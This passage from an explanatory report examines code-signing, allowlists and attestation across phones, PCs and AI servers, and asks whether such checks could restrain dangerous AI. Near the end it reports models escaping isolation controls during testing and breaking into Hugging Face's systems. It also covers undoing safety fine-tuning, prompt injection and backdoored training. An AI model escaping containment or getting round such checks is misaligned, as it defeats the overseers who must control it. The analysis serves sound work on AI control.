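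The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) was more worried about governments. Apple had recently removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, at least partly because of government threats, and Google had quickly followed. EFF argued that requiring developers to register would encourage authorities to block apps they dislike, and that a database of nearly every Android developer would encourage them to ask for names. The developer of a privacy tool for dissidents might face prosecution if Google handed over her name. EFF also thought Google had a commercial motive, because a US court had ordered it to stop penalising developers who used rival stores, and registration would give it a new form of control over them.

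Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open* (2026) added another organisation to the protest. Keep Android Open, the campaign behind the letter, argues that malware authors can register too. They can, but they would need a new identity each time Google banned them. Google's case rests on this added difficulty, which nobody outside the company has measured.

Google made two concessions in November 2025. Students and hobbyists could have a free account that required no government ID but limited them to a small number of devices, and experienced users could still install unregistered apps through what Google calls the "advanced flow". According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, the owner turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching her, restarts the phone, waits a day and then proves her identity with a fingerprint, face or PIN. She can then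 allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. The restart cuts off a scammer who is on the phone or watching the screen, and the wait gives the victim time to ask someone else.

So Keep Android Open is wrong to say that there is no opt-out. Its better argument is that the opt-out also depends on Google Play services, so Google could tighten or remove it without asking owners. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that 82% of respondents to a poll on the website Android Authority called the current opt-out overkill or said that it made Android less open, though the site attracts enthusiasts, who are hardly typical phone owners.

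Google also narrowed the first phase of the rule, which took effect on 30 September 2026, to apps from seven stores: Google Play and those of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Vivo and Transsion. Infobae's *Android comienza a bloquear APK no verificados en varios países* (2026) described early user reports that apps from F-Droid and the code-sharing site GitHub were also affected. Google says that the first phase does not cover direct sideloading or other stores, so those reports may be mistaken or describe a different warning.

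By late November 2026 the rule still applied in only those four countries. According to Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026), Google will extend it to every country from January 2027, starting with the same seven stores and adding all other sources over several months. Google has raised the hobbyist limit from 20 devices to 50. It says that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installations worldwide. Because a few very popular apps account for a large share of installations, the rest could still include a great many small apps.

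It is too early to know whether the rule reduces fraud. The first phase doesn't cover direct sideloading, which is the method used in the scam Google described. Google Play already verified its developers, so the change has mainly affected the other six stores so far. The effect on independent developers is also unclear until F-Droid's apps come under the rule. People in sanctioned countries can't register, because US law prohibits Google from doing business with them. Google will not run the check on phones in comprehensively sanctioned countries, but developers there will lose ordinary users everywhere else.

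### Macs and ordinary PCs

A Mac can run apps from outside Apple's store, but by default it checks that Apple has scanned them. The developer uploads the finished program to Apple, where an automated service looks for known malware and signing errors. Apple calls this process notarization and made it standard in 2020. It doesn't judge whether the program is useful or tasteful. If the program passes, Apple issues a record that a Mac can check when it first opens the program. Owners can still open a program that Apple has not notarized, but since 2024 they have had to do so through the system settings.

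Macs with Apple's own processors also refuse to run native code that has no signature. The signature needn't identify anyone, though, and the programming tools add one automatically.

Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, compared the two systems in court in 2021, when the games company Epic was suing Apple over its control of the iPhone. He testified that the Mac had a level of malware that Apple did not find acceptable and that the iPhone did far better. He was not a neutral witness, since Apple needed the court to believe that its restrictions protected people, but he was also criticising one of his own company's products. The comparison is useful because the same company makes both systems. However, it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to approval, because iPhone apps are also much more restricted in what they can reach while running.

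Windows is strictest about drivers, which run inside the kernel and can do the most damage. 64-bit Vista required drivers to be signed, and since 2016 new ones have generally needed Microsoft's own signature. Ordinary programs don't need to be signed. Windows warns people about unfamiliar downloads, but they can usually run them anyway.

Microsoft added Smart App Control to Windows 11 in 2022. When someone starts a program, Windows checks it with a Microsoft service that predicts whether it is safe. If the service can't make a confident prediction, Windows blocks the program unless it is signed with a certificate from a recognised authority. The owner can't make an exception for a single program without turning the whole feature off. At first, turning it back on required reinstalling Windows. Microsoft doesn't enable it on every PC, because it would interrupt some people too often.

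Companies can impose a full allowlist on their own Windows machines, with their administrators approving the code. The best-known evidence that this helps comes from Australia's signals intelligence agency, which said in 2011 that four measures would have stopped at least 85% of the intrusions it had dealt with. One was an allowlist, and two others were prompt updates to programs and to the operating system. The agency did not say how many intrusions the allowlist would have stopped alone.

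### Servers that have to identify themselves

All these machines check programs on behalf of the person or company that controls them. In June 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which lets an iPhone check the software on a remote server before sending it any data. It is the closest existing example of enforced provenance in an AI service.

When a request to the iPhone's AI features needs a larger model than the phone can run, the phone sends it to Apple's servers. Apple wanted to assure users that its own staff could not read these requests, so the servers run only signed code and have no general tool that lets administrators log in and inspect them. Apple publishes the hash of every version of the servers' software in a transparency log. Before sending a request, the phone obtains attestations from the servers, compares their software with the log, and encrypts the request so that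 only servers running listed software can read it.

Apple also publishes the software itself so that researchers can run it on a Mac and look for flaws, and it offers up to $1 million for the most serious ones. It has released source code for only some components, so researchers have to work from the executables for the rest. Apple is still the only approver, and the log can't stop it from approving bad software. But Apple can't secretly send one user's requests to a server running a special version, because the phone would reject any version missing from the log, which researchers can also read.

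Meta and Google have since built similar services. In April 2025 Meta announced Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp. The service runs in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that shield data even from the machine's operator. The user's phone compares the server's attestation with a list of acceptable software that a third party keeps. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which uses attestation and Google's own AI chips. So this kind of check works at the scale of a consumer AI product and on more than one company's hardware.

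Private Cloud Compute protects the user's data but does not limit the AI. It would give the same assurance about a harmful model as about a harmless one, provided the server's software was in the log. The phone's refusal to send a request matters to the server only because the server needs the request. Someone running a dangerous AI on their own machines needs nothing from an iPhone, so another party would have to withhold something the AI did need, such as electricity, network access or the use of the chips.

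### The law pulls both ways

Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required the largest technology companies to let people install apps and app stores from other companies. Apple complied by allowing rival stores on iPhones in the EU, and did the same in Japan in December 2025 under a similar law.

But people in the EU still can't run whatever they like on an iPhone, because Apple signs every app, whichever store it comes from. The Act permits measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the device, and Apple requires a basic review by software and staff, which it also calls notarization. Under these limits, Apple has had to accept apps it dislikes. In 2025 it publicly objected to a pornography app offered by a rival store, but it had notarized the app. Apple has also used the review to keep out UTM SE, a program that lets an iPhone imitate an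 ordinary PC. It refused the program in June 2024, both for its own store and for others, then approved it a few weeks later.

Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, objected on Google's behalf to measures under the Act that would give other companies' AI agents deep access to Android phones, saying that the measures would undermine Android's security. Google has an obvious interest in favouring its own agent, but the security concern is real, because an agent that can operate other apps can do a good deal of harm without installing anything.

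Regulators have also pushed manufacturers to lock devices. In 2015 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked makers of Wi-Fi routers how they would prevent owners from installing other firmware, because a router with altered radio settings can interfere with airport weather radar. TP-Link, a large manufacturer, blocked all outside firmware on its US routers, which it found easier than locking only the radio settings. The FCC said it had wanted to protect only those settings, and in a 2016 settlement TP-Link agreed to work on letting owners install other firmware again. The FCC was trying to protect the public from what owners might run, as a rule about dangerous AI would.

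### One vendor, and a door for developers

Each of these checks depends on a company that can change the whole product. Nintendo and Apple design the hardware, write the system software and hold the keys. Google makes few Android phones, but manufacturers need its certification to include its services, and it can update those services on phones that other companies sold years ago. Microsoft has less control over the PC and far more old software to support, and its check on ordinary programs is the weakest. It could be stricter in S mode because that was a separate product whose buyers had agreed to the limits.

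The makers also need people to write new programs, and nobody can get approval for every draft. Every maker therefore gives developers some way to run unapproved code.

| Machine | How can Ana run a draft that nobody has reviewed? | What limits her? |
|---|---|---|
| PlayStation or Switch | On special hardware, once the maker accepts her as a developer | The maker's contract |
| Xbox | She registers as a developer and puts her own console in developer mode | Games from the shop won't run until she switches back |
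| iPhone | She signs it with a certificate that Apple issues to her | With a free account, the app stops working after seven days |
| Chromebook | She uses the Linux area or developer mode | Developer mode erases her files |
| Android phone | She installs it from a computer with ADB, a developer's tool | She needs a computer; no registration or waiting period applies |
| Mac | She builds and runs it | Other people's Macs will object to it |
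| Windows PC | She builds and runs it | She may have to turn off Smart App Control |

These routes barely weaken protection against malware. A criminal wants to reach thousands of strangers, and few of them will register as developers or connect their phones to a computer because he asks. The delays and device limits are meant to keep that number small.

With dangerous AI, the person to be stopped may be the developer. A laboratory training a new model runs an unreviewed program on machines it controls, and the program could cause harm without reaching strangers' phones. A seven-day expiry would be little obstacle if the laboratory could sign the program again. None of these companies has closed this gap by stopping developers from running unapproved code, because that would also stop people from writing the programs that make its product worth buying.

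## Why does checking executables miss much of what a general-purpose computer runs?

Even if device makers closed every developer route, Ana could still run an unreviewed program on most computers. She could write it in the programming language Python and leave it as text. Another program, called an interpreter, reads the text and carries out its instructions. When Ana starts her photo program, the kernel checks the interpreter, finds a valid signature and runs it. The interpreter then opens Ana's file much as a word processor opens a letter, and the kernel treats the file as data.

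An interpreter is a software version of Turing's universal machine. Approving the Python interpreter therefore means approving every program anyone could write in Python, unless something else checks those programs, which are often called scripts.

### Scripts, web pages and documents

Linux developers spent years trying to extend the check to scripts. Slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference list four earlier designs, and the kernel's *History log* shows that Linux adopted the current one in January 2025. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check*, an interpreter can now check whether the kernel would let a script run directly as a program. An administrator can tell interpreters to refuse any script that fails this test, and a separate setting tells them to refuse commands a user types, which are much harder to check because there is no file. Both settings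 are off by default.

This works only if each interpreter's developers program it to query the kernel and obey the answer. Windows also relies on the program running the script to handle enforcement, according to Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)*. In an older version of the page, Microsoft warned that Windows may log a script as "blocked" when the interpreter has not completely stopped it.

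Almost every web page contains a JavaScript program that the browser runs even though no approver has reviewed it. Browser makers rely on confinement instead of approval, so they run the program in a sandbox, which prevents it from reading the user's files or starting other programs. According to the Linux documentation, this is an acceptable reason for browsers to skip the script check. A Python script on a server, by contrast, can open any file its user can. Apple's optional Lockdown Mode, for people who expect targeted attacks, stops the browser from translating a page's code into processor instructions, but the browser still runs that code by a slower method.

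Documents can carry programs too. Palladium's critics worried about Word macros, and a macro later helped a researcher take over a laptop in S mode. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet. The security company Proofpoint counted about 66% fewer attacks with macro-enabled attachments in June 2022 than in October 2021, before Microsoft announced the change. Over the same period, attackers moved to other kinds of files.

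A file can also take control of an approved program that was never meant to run instructions from files, if the program has a suitable flaw. In September 2021 Apple repaired such a flaw in the picture-handling software of the iPhone, which starts only code that Apple has approved. Google's security researchers found that a malicious file had made this software behave like a small general-purpose computer. Apple issued the repair six days after receiving evidence from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, but Citizen Lab believed that customers of the spyware company NSO Group had been exploiting the flaw since at least February.

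Attackers don't always need to exploit a flaw, because Windows comes with many administrative tools that can download files, run scripts or change settings, and an allowlist normally approves them as part of the system. Even a carefully managed allowlist therefore needs a list of known dangers as well. The Australian Signals Directorate (2011), the intelligence agency whose advice on allowlists is widely used, recommends blocking the programs on Microsoft's list of approved programs that attackers often misuse. It also recommends that the allowlist cover scripts, installers and software libraries, and it tells organisations to keep their antivirus software.

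### One program, two sets of weights

With a script, an approver could at least read the instructions. AI models are harder to deal with because their behaviour comes from numbers.

Suppose Ana adds a tiny model to her photo program to decide which pictures to post in a public album. For each picture, the program sets L to 1 if it shows a landscape and D to 1 if it shows an identity document, and otherwise leaves them at 0. It then computes a score and posts the picture if the score is above zero:

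score = a × L + b × D

The weights, a and b, are in a separate file that the program reads when it starts.

| Weights in the file | Score for a landscape | Score for a passport | What the program posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = −3 | 2 | −3 | The landscape |
| a = −3, b = 2 | −3 | 2 | The passport |

The executable has the same hash in both rows. An approver who had read every line of Ana's code still couldn't say which picture it would post.

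A check on executables does not cover a large language model's weights, which are stored as data. A typical machine starts a signed copy of Python, which loads a signed machine-learning library, which opens a file of weights. Every executable passes its check. The library multiplies and adds the numbers in the file, and depending on those numbers, the result can be a translator or an agent that looks for weaknesses in other people's computers. The code that runs a model can be very short. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program of about 700 lines that could run models from Meta's Llama 2 family. The largest model in that family has 70 billion weights, which fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each.

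Older file formats for weights could also contain ordinary program code, which ran when someone loaded the file. Developers have largely fixed this by adopting formats such as safetensors, which holds only numbers and their labels. The newer formats keep malware out of the file, but the table above still applies because its two files contain only numbers.

### Signing the weights

One response is to sign the weights as well. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues describe a tool for this in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025), an announcement from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. It works for models of any size or format. Maruseac and colleagues recommend checking the signature when someone uploads a model to a sharing site, chooses it for an application, or uses it to build another model.

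This would prevent some accidents and attacks. If an intruder replaced the weights on a company's server, the new hashes would not match. An approver could also list the hashes of acceptable models and have machines load nothing else, which would bring weights under the same rule as executables. The OpenSSF team calls its release "just the first step" and hopes to cover training data and other records later. The industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) also envisages this in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

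Data centres rarely enforce the check so far. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, studied software that starts AI models on large groups of servers. These systems can verify a program's signature before admitting it, but the weights usually arrive afterwards in a separate download, and the server runs whatever it receives. The chip company NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but customers have to set up verification themselves.

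Checking a file by hashing it as it downloads adds little delay. Kliukovkin measured a 140-gigabyte download that took 40.7 minutes, or about 57 megabytes per second. A modern processor can hash data many times faster than that, so it can hash each piece while waiting for the next. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used system for serving AI models, whose developers were still reviewing the design when the study appeared.

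A harder problem is that many people don't run the weights the developer signed. To fit a model onto a laptop, volunteers and companies round its weights to fewer digits, a process called quantization. At four bits per weight, the 140-gigabyte model shrinks to about 35 gigabytes. The smaller file has a different hash, so the developer's signature doesn't apply to it.

The converter could sign the new file, but the signature would show only who made it. To check that the file was converted faithfully from the original, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes, as with a reproducible build. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at 198 of the most downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion in a controlled way. Only 19 gave the version of the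 conversion software, and none described the compiler settings and type of processor, which affect how the computer rounds numbers.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four of the better documented collections. Using only the published information, they matched none of their main target files. After they worked out two missing details, they matched seven out of eight exactly on PC processors. One compiler setting also made the results identical on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. So this gap looks fixable if publishers keep better records, but that would only protect against dishonest converters. If the original weights are harmful, an honest conversion produces a harmful model whose hashes all match.

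### A record of the training

To judge the original weights, an approver might want to know how they were produced. Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that rebuilding can settle this for ordinary software but seldom works for AI, because training twice with the same code and data can give different weights, and retraining a large model would be extremely expensive. So for an approver to know how the weights were produced, somebody has to record the training as it happens.

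Their organisations, the Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril, built a prototype called AICert. It rents a server with a TPM and records the start-up software in the TPM's registers. It then adds the hash of the training code and data to one register, trains the model, and adds the hash of the finished weights to another. The cloud company's TPM signs a report of all the registers. Anyone who has the data can check its hash against the report and so confirm that the weights came from that process.

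Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* states that the certificate shows only that particular code ran on some data, and that someone else has to examine both. So Aguirre and Millet go too far when they claim that a verifier can use this record to establish that the training introduced no backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain input triggers it. They acknowledge that the prototype can't detect poisoned data, which is one way of creating a backdoor. A genuine certificate could therefore accompany a model that someone had deliberately corrupted. The prototype covers only fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts an existing model, and at the time no outside party had audited it.

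Later work makes such records more informative. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a method meant to show both that a developer used certain data and that it did not use other data. The method checks a sample of the training steps, because full cryptographic proofs take a great deal of computation or work only on tiny models. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes a system that attests to properties of large models during both training and use, and its developers ran it on current Intel and NVIDIA hardware.

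An approver could learn a good deal from these records, such as whether a laboratory had trained its model on a library of dangerous biology. It would be harder to learn what the model will try to do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that training records might one day show that a developer had trained a model to follow a particular written set of principles, but it treats verifying a model's goals as an open problem, partly because models may not have precisely defined goals. A developer can also follow the right procedure and still get a model that behaves badly, in which case an approval based on accurate records would be a mistake.

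### The rest of the system

Suppose an approver has examined a set of weights thoroughly and signed them. People can still change the system around them.

In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues reported that they had used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. A machine that accepted only approved weights would refuse the result because its hash is new. It would also refuse the thousands of harmless variations that companies make, unless the approver examined each one. Some variations are adapters, small add-on files that a server combines with the main model while it is running. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists this mixing of models, adapters and prompt templates among the reasons that ordinary software signing fits AI poorly. An approver who signs the main model and each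 adapter separately may not have tested them together.

**Prompts.** A model's weights stay the same whether a user asks it to find faults in her own website or in a stranger's. The prompt also includes any text the model reads while it works, such as an email or web page. That text can contain instructions the user never saw, and the model may follow them, much as a flawed program can act on a malicious file. Developers have reduced this problem but not eliminated it.

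A model that can only reply to its user is much less dangerous than the same model with access to a bank account, a laboratory's ordering system or a command line. The software that connects a model to these tools may be a few lines of script.

Signing a model's weights doesn't prevent anyone from using unsigned ones. Some program has to verify the signature and stop if it is missing, and on a general-purpose computer the owner can delete that check or write another program without it. Writing one can take little work, since Karpathy's is only 700 lines long.

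Checking executables does help here, because a machine that runs only approved code would block Karpathy's program, or a copy of the official software with the check removed. But if Python is on the allowlist and its scripts go unchecked, the owner can write the same loader in Python. Less obvious programs can also run a model. In 2024 the software developer Ishan Anand reproduced a small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, entirely in the cells of an Excel spreadsheet. It was very slow, and no one could usefully run a modern model that way, but web pages can already run small language models at a useful speed in an ordinary browser.

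To enforce a rule about weights, an approver has to control every program on the machine that could do the multiplication fast enough. That is possible on a server that does one job, but a machine restricted this tightly is no longer much use for general computing.

### Code that an AI writes

The checks in earlier sections assume that somebody writes a program, sends it to an approver and later runs it. AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, often write a program, run it, read the error message and try again within seconds. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported, and an AI company probably uses AI to write code much more than most other companies do. The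 figure also leaves out the throwaway scripts that agents write to complete a task and never save.

One option is to approve each program. Suppose an agent writes 60 short programs in an hour and a person needs 10 minutes to review each one:

60 × 10 minutes = 600 minutes = 10 hours of review

One agent would keep ten reviewers busy and would spend most of its time waiting for them. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion would hold unless reviewers were much faster. An automatic approver could keep up, but if it signed everything the agent produced, the signature would show only which agent wrote the code. To do more, the approver would need a way to judge programs, such as the proofs of behaviour that Tegmark and Omohundro want.

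*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes instead that humans certify reusable parts in advance, and that an agent assemble its programs from them. This would spare reviewers a lot of repetition and keep out badly written components, but it would not establish what the assembled program does. One certified part might read Ana's photographs and another might send files over the internet. Both are useful, but a program that joins them could send her pictures to a stranger.

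The second option is to approve the agent and let it run whatever it writes. This takes far fewer decisions, and it is roughly how companies treat a human programmer. The approver would need to identify the whole agent, including its weights, standing instructions and tools. Attestation could in principle report all of these, but according to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), a machine can report which version of a model it is running only if its builders have included the model in the measurements, and not all builders do.

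Whoever approves an agent also assumes that it will behave as it did in testing and that knowing who made it is a reason to trust it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing its own models when they got past controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. A check on the models' origin would have passed them.

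The remaining option is to let the agent write any code it likes but limit what that code can do, as browsers do with web pages. According to Microsoft, when a company sets an allowlist in Windows, the PowerShell interpreter gives approved scripts full powers and runs all others in a restricted mode, where certain actions produce an error. An agent's new script could therefore sort a table of figures without anyone's approval, but it could not call sensitive parts of the operating system.

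Confinement can also limit approved programs. *Building a Robust Risk-Based Access Control System* (2026) describes a defence against ransomware on Linux. Its policy allowed one user to run OpenSSL, a standard encryption tool, but only on files in her own folders. Linux blocked the tool when it tried to encrypt files anywhere else. A similar policy could restrict the technicians' disk-erasing tool from the first section. In the experiment, the software that monitored for suspicious behaviour took up about half of the test machine's memory and often used nearly all of its processor capacity.

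Of the three options, confinement seems the best fit for code that exists for a few seconds, because nobody has to predict what the code will do. But useful agents need access to important systems. An agent that repairs a company's payment software has to be able to change that software, which means it can also damage it, and no sandbox can prevent the damage without also preventing the repair. The sandbox is also a program with flaws of its own, and a capable agent may be better than the sandbox's builders at finding them. A sensible operator would probably combine the options by approving the agent, confining most of the code it writes, and having a person review the few programs that will affect something important.

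### What a shorter list still prevents

Allowlists are still useful, because most attackers are not advanced AI, and a machine that refuses unknown executables stops many of them.

The Australian Signals Directorate's figure of 85% covered an allowlist combined with three other measures, and the agency qualified it by noting that the attackers had used unsophisticated techniques. The figure therefore suggests that these measures work well against ordinary criminals and spies, but it is weak evidence that they would stop an opponent that can look for a way around the list.

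A more recent claim is stronger but less reliable. Kim Oppalfens of AppControl.AI, which sells allowlisting for Windows, reviewed Microsoft's reports on the attack campaigns of 2025 and concluded that an allowlist would have blocked every one. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Most of the attackers had probably also planned for victims without an allowlist. If allowlists had been common, they might have chosen another method, as attackers did when Microsoft blocked macros.

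Allowlists remain rare on general-purpose machines because people use these machines for so many legitimate purposes. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) attributes the historical preference for blocking known threats to the large volume of valid activity on such machines. *Cyber Defense as a Complex Adaptive System* (2017) models an allowlist in a large imaginary government agency, where a similar difficulty arises because offices do different work and their software needs change over time.

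How much this restriction protects against a dangerous AI depends on whose computers are restricted. An AI that copies itself onto a stranger's computer needs a program there that can load its weights and run them at a useful speed. If the computer accepts only a few approved programs and none of them can do this, the AI can store a copy there but can't run it usefully. Restricting millions of office computers, cash registers and hospital machines in this way would leave such an AI fewer places to run, and would help against ordinary malware even if the AI never appeared. It would do much less in the laboratory that created the AI, where researchers need interpreters, compilers and fast processors, and need to run code that they or their agents have just written.

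## Who would approve code, and what happens when approval goes wrong?

A shop can write the short list of programs allowed on its own cash registers, but a rule against dangerous AI needs an approver that the people running the AI can't overrule. Many machines would run only the code that approver had approved, so one mistake or stolen signing key could affect all of them.

The hardware maker is the easiest choice of approver, because it already decides which public key goes into the chip and knows the product well enough to repair the checking software. But it would be judging its own customers, and an AI chip company may depend on a few very large ones. The computer's owner can't be the approver, because she would be checking the code she runs herself.

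A government can compel a laboratory to hand over evidence and punish it for lying, which no manufacturer can do. But a government's authority stops at its border, and it may want the AI for its own army or police. An international body could cover several countries, but governments would first have to agree to create it, and it would depend on them for money and access.

ICANN, a private non-profit organisation in California, already holds a key that computers all over the world accept. It coordinates the internet's system of names and uses the key to sign the top level of that directory. In February 2022, days after the Russian invasion began, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to cut off Russian domains such as .ru. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral. Neutrality would be harder for an approver of AI, which would have to judge what a system might do rather than only vouch for entries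 in a directory, and governments would disagree about those judgements.

### Three signatures out of five

ICANN's staff can sign with the root key of the internet's domain name system only when at least three of seven appointed keyholders attend, so no one person can use the key alone. An approver of code could use the same arrangement, called threshold approval.

Suppose a chip maker, two governments, an international agency and an independent laboratory each hold a key. Every machine stores the five public keys and runs a program only if its hash carries at least three valid signatures. A thief who wants to approve a bad program has to steal three keys. Three holders can also block a good program by refusing to sign, because that leaves only two signatures. If the rule requires t signatures from n holders:

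keys a thief must steal: t

holders who can block a program: n − t + 1

These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so with five holders, any change that makes theft harder makes blocking easier. To see how much this matters, suppose each key has a 10% chance of being stolen, each holder has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a good program, and none of these events affects the others. With three of five, the chance that a thief gets enough keys is:

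10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or 0.9%

| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Holders who can block | Chance a thief can approve a bad program | Chance holders block a good program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

A single approver would have a 10% chance of each failure, so a three-of-five rule makes each failure about twelve times less likely. The Gateway that the LessWrong essay proposed belongs in the bottom row, because any one of its members could stop everything. Ordinary PCs are closer to the top row. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, the PC's maker and Microsoft may each hold a key exchange key, and a thief needs only one of these keys to change the lists.

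The invented percentages hold only if the failures are independent. If three holders keep their keys on the same kind of server, one flaw could expose all three. If all five rely on the same mistaken laboratory report, they will all approve the same bad program. Adding holders also creates more ways for a routine signing to go wrong. In February 2020, ICANN had to postpone a signing for several days because the lock on a safe had failed.

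A designer could require different numbers of signatures for different decisions. Some proposals for AI chips would require several parties to sign any change to a chip's rules. Withdrawing an approval could take fewer signatures than granting one, so that signers can act quickly in an emergency, but a smaller group could then also shut down a competitor's program.

### How bad programs got good signatures

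The best-known failures of approval had different causes, and extra signatures would have prevented only some of them.

| Case | What failed | How far it spread | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2010 | Somebody stole signing keys from two Taiwanese hardware companies | About 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran | About five months after the first theft was put to use |
| Flame, 2012 | Spies forged a Microsoft certificate | About 1,000 computers, mainly in the Middle East | At least two years |
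| SolarWinds, 2020 | Intruders altered a program before its maker signed it | Up to 18,000 organisations received it; the intruders went further into about 100 companies and nine US agencies | Almost nine months |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | A trusted maintainer added malicious code | Mostly test versions of Linux systems | About five weeks after release |
| Windows drivers, 2021–2023 | Microsoft signed malicious drivers | The security company Sophos counted 100 with Microsoft's signature | Up to about two years |

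Threshold approval would have helped most against Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, because the attackers would have needed keys from several organisations to sign the same file. The certification authority revoked the first certificate used to sign Stuxnet about a month after a Belarusian antivirus firm reported the malware. The next day, researchers found a new version signed with a second company's certificate.

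The makers of Flame, a spying program, didn't need to steal a key because Microsoft was still issuing some certificates with an outdated hash function. Researchers had learned to make two different files with the same hash under this function, and in 2008 they publicly forged a certificate this way. Microsoft withdrew trust from the affected certificates within a week of the first public reports on Flame, but it could have stopped using the function more than three years earlier.

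SolarWinds sold network management software. Intruders whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence changed the program while the company's systems were building it, so the source code looked clean and the signature was genuine. Five approvers who examined the finished executable might all have signed it. An independent organisation that rebuilt the program from source would probably have noticed that its executable differed from the one SolarWinds signed, as long as its own build server was clean.

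XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, became a maintainer, and released versions that contained a backdoor. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it while investigating why logins to a test machine took half a second longer than usual. Part of the malicious code was in the release package but not in the public source, so comparing the two might have exposed it. Checking the signatures would not have, because Jia Tan was authorized to sign releases and the signatures correctly showed who had made them.

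Developers with accounts in Microsoft's developer programme submitted malicious Windows drivers, and Microsoft signed them, so nobody had to steal or forge anything. Some of the drivers helped ransomware gangs switch off security software. Microsoft blocked the drivers and suspended the accounts after outside companies reported them.

Outsiders found the problem first in all five cases, usually because they saw a program do something odd. The sample is biased, since bad programs that an approver catches early don't become scandals. Still, the pattern is a reason to let independent researchers examine approved programs and the machines that run them. Some locked devices make this difficult.

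### Withdrawing an approval

A program's signature remains mathematically valid even after the program is found to be bad. The approver then has to tell every machine to refuse the program, and on PCs this has taken years.

In February 2026 the security company ESET (2026) reported 11 small boot loaders, called shims, that Microsoft had signed long before. A shim lets Linux and other systems start on a PC with Secure Boot. Microsoft signs the shim, and the shim then checks the next program against keys that its supplier chose, so Microsoft had in effect let the suppliers approve code too. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* (2026), some shims dated from 2013. They came with Linux systems, a disk-wiping tool and the software that Finland uses for school-leaving exams. Any PC that trusted Microsoft's certificate for outside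 software would accept the shims, so people who didn't use those products were also at risk.

The shims' developers had fixed the underlying flaws years earlier. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains in *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* that suppliers had adapted old versions without updating them, and that nobody had revoked those versions. Microsoft revoked the 11 shims on 9 June, about four months after the report. PCs may still trust other vulnerable shims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Eleven Vulnerable UEFI Shims Enable Secure Boot Bypass* notes that shim submissions have had an open catalogue only since 2017, and that nobody knows how many older shims PCs still trust.

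A PC's deny list can run out of space because it is kept in a small memory on the motherboard. In 2020 a flaw called BootHole forced the industry to add three certificates and 150 hashes to the list. According to Debian's *SBAT.md*, these took up 10 of the 32 kilobytes typically available, so about three such events would fill the list. The same document describes SBAT, a scheme that revokes versions instead of individual files. Suppose Ana wrote a boot loader with an SBAT number of 1, and raised the number to 2 when she fixed a serious flaw. A single short entry requiring at least 2 would then block every faulty copy, even if many companies had compiled their own. SBAT uses far less space, but the oldest shims were released before it existed and don't check the numbers.

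**Working machines.** A faulty boot loader may also be the only one a computer has, so revoking it can stop the machine from starting. The security bulletin advises administrators to update the allow list before the deny list, and to test both first. Burmashev, a Linux developer at Oracle, wrote in *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions* (2024) that updates that year had caused start-up failures on computers with two operating systems. Microsoft sent out one of those updates in August 2024 and did not fully fix the problem until May 2025. According to Ubuntu's *SBAT Revocations*, users have to reset their Secure Boot keys before they can start certain old Ubuntu releases.

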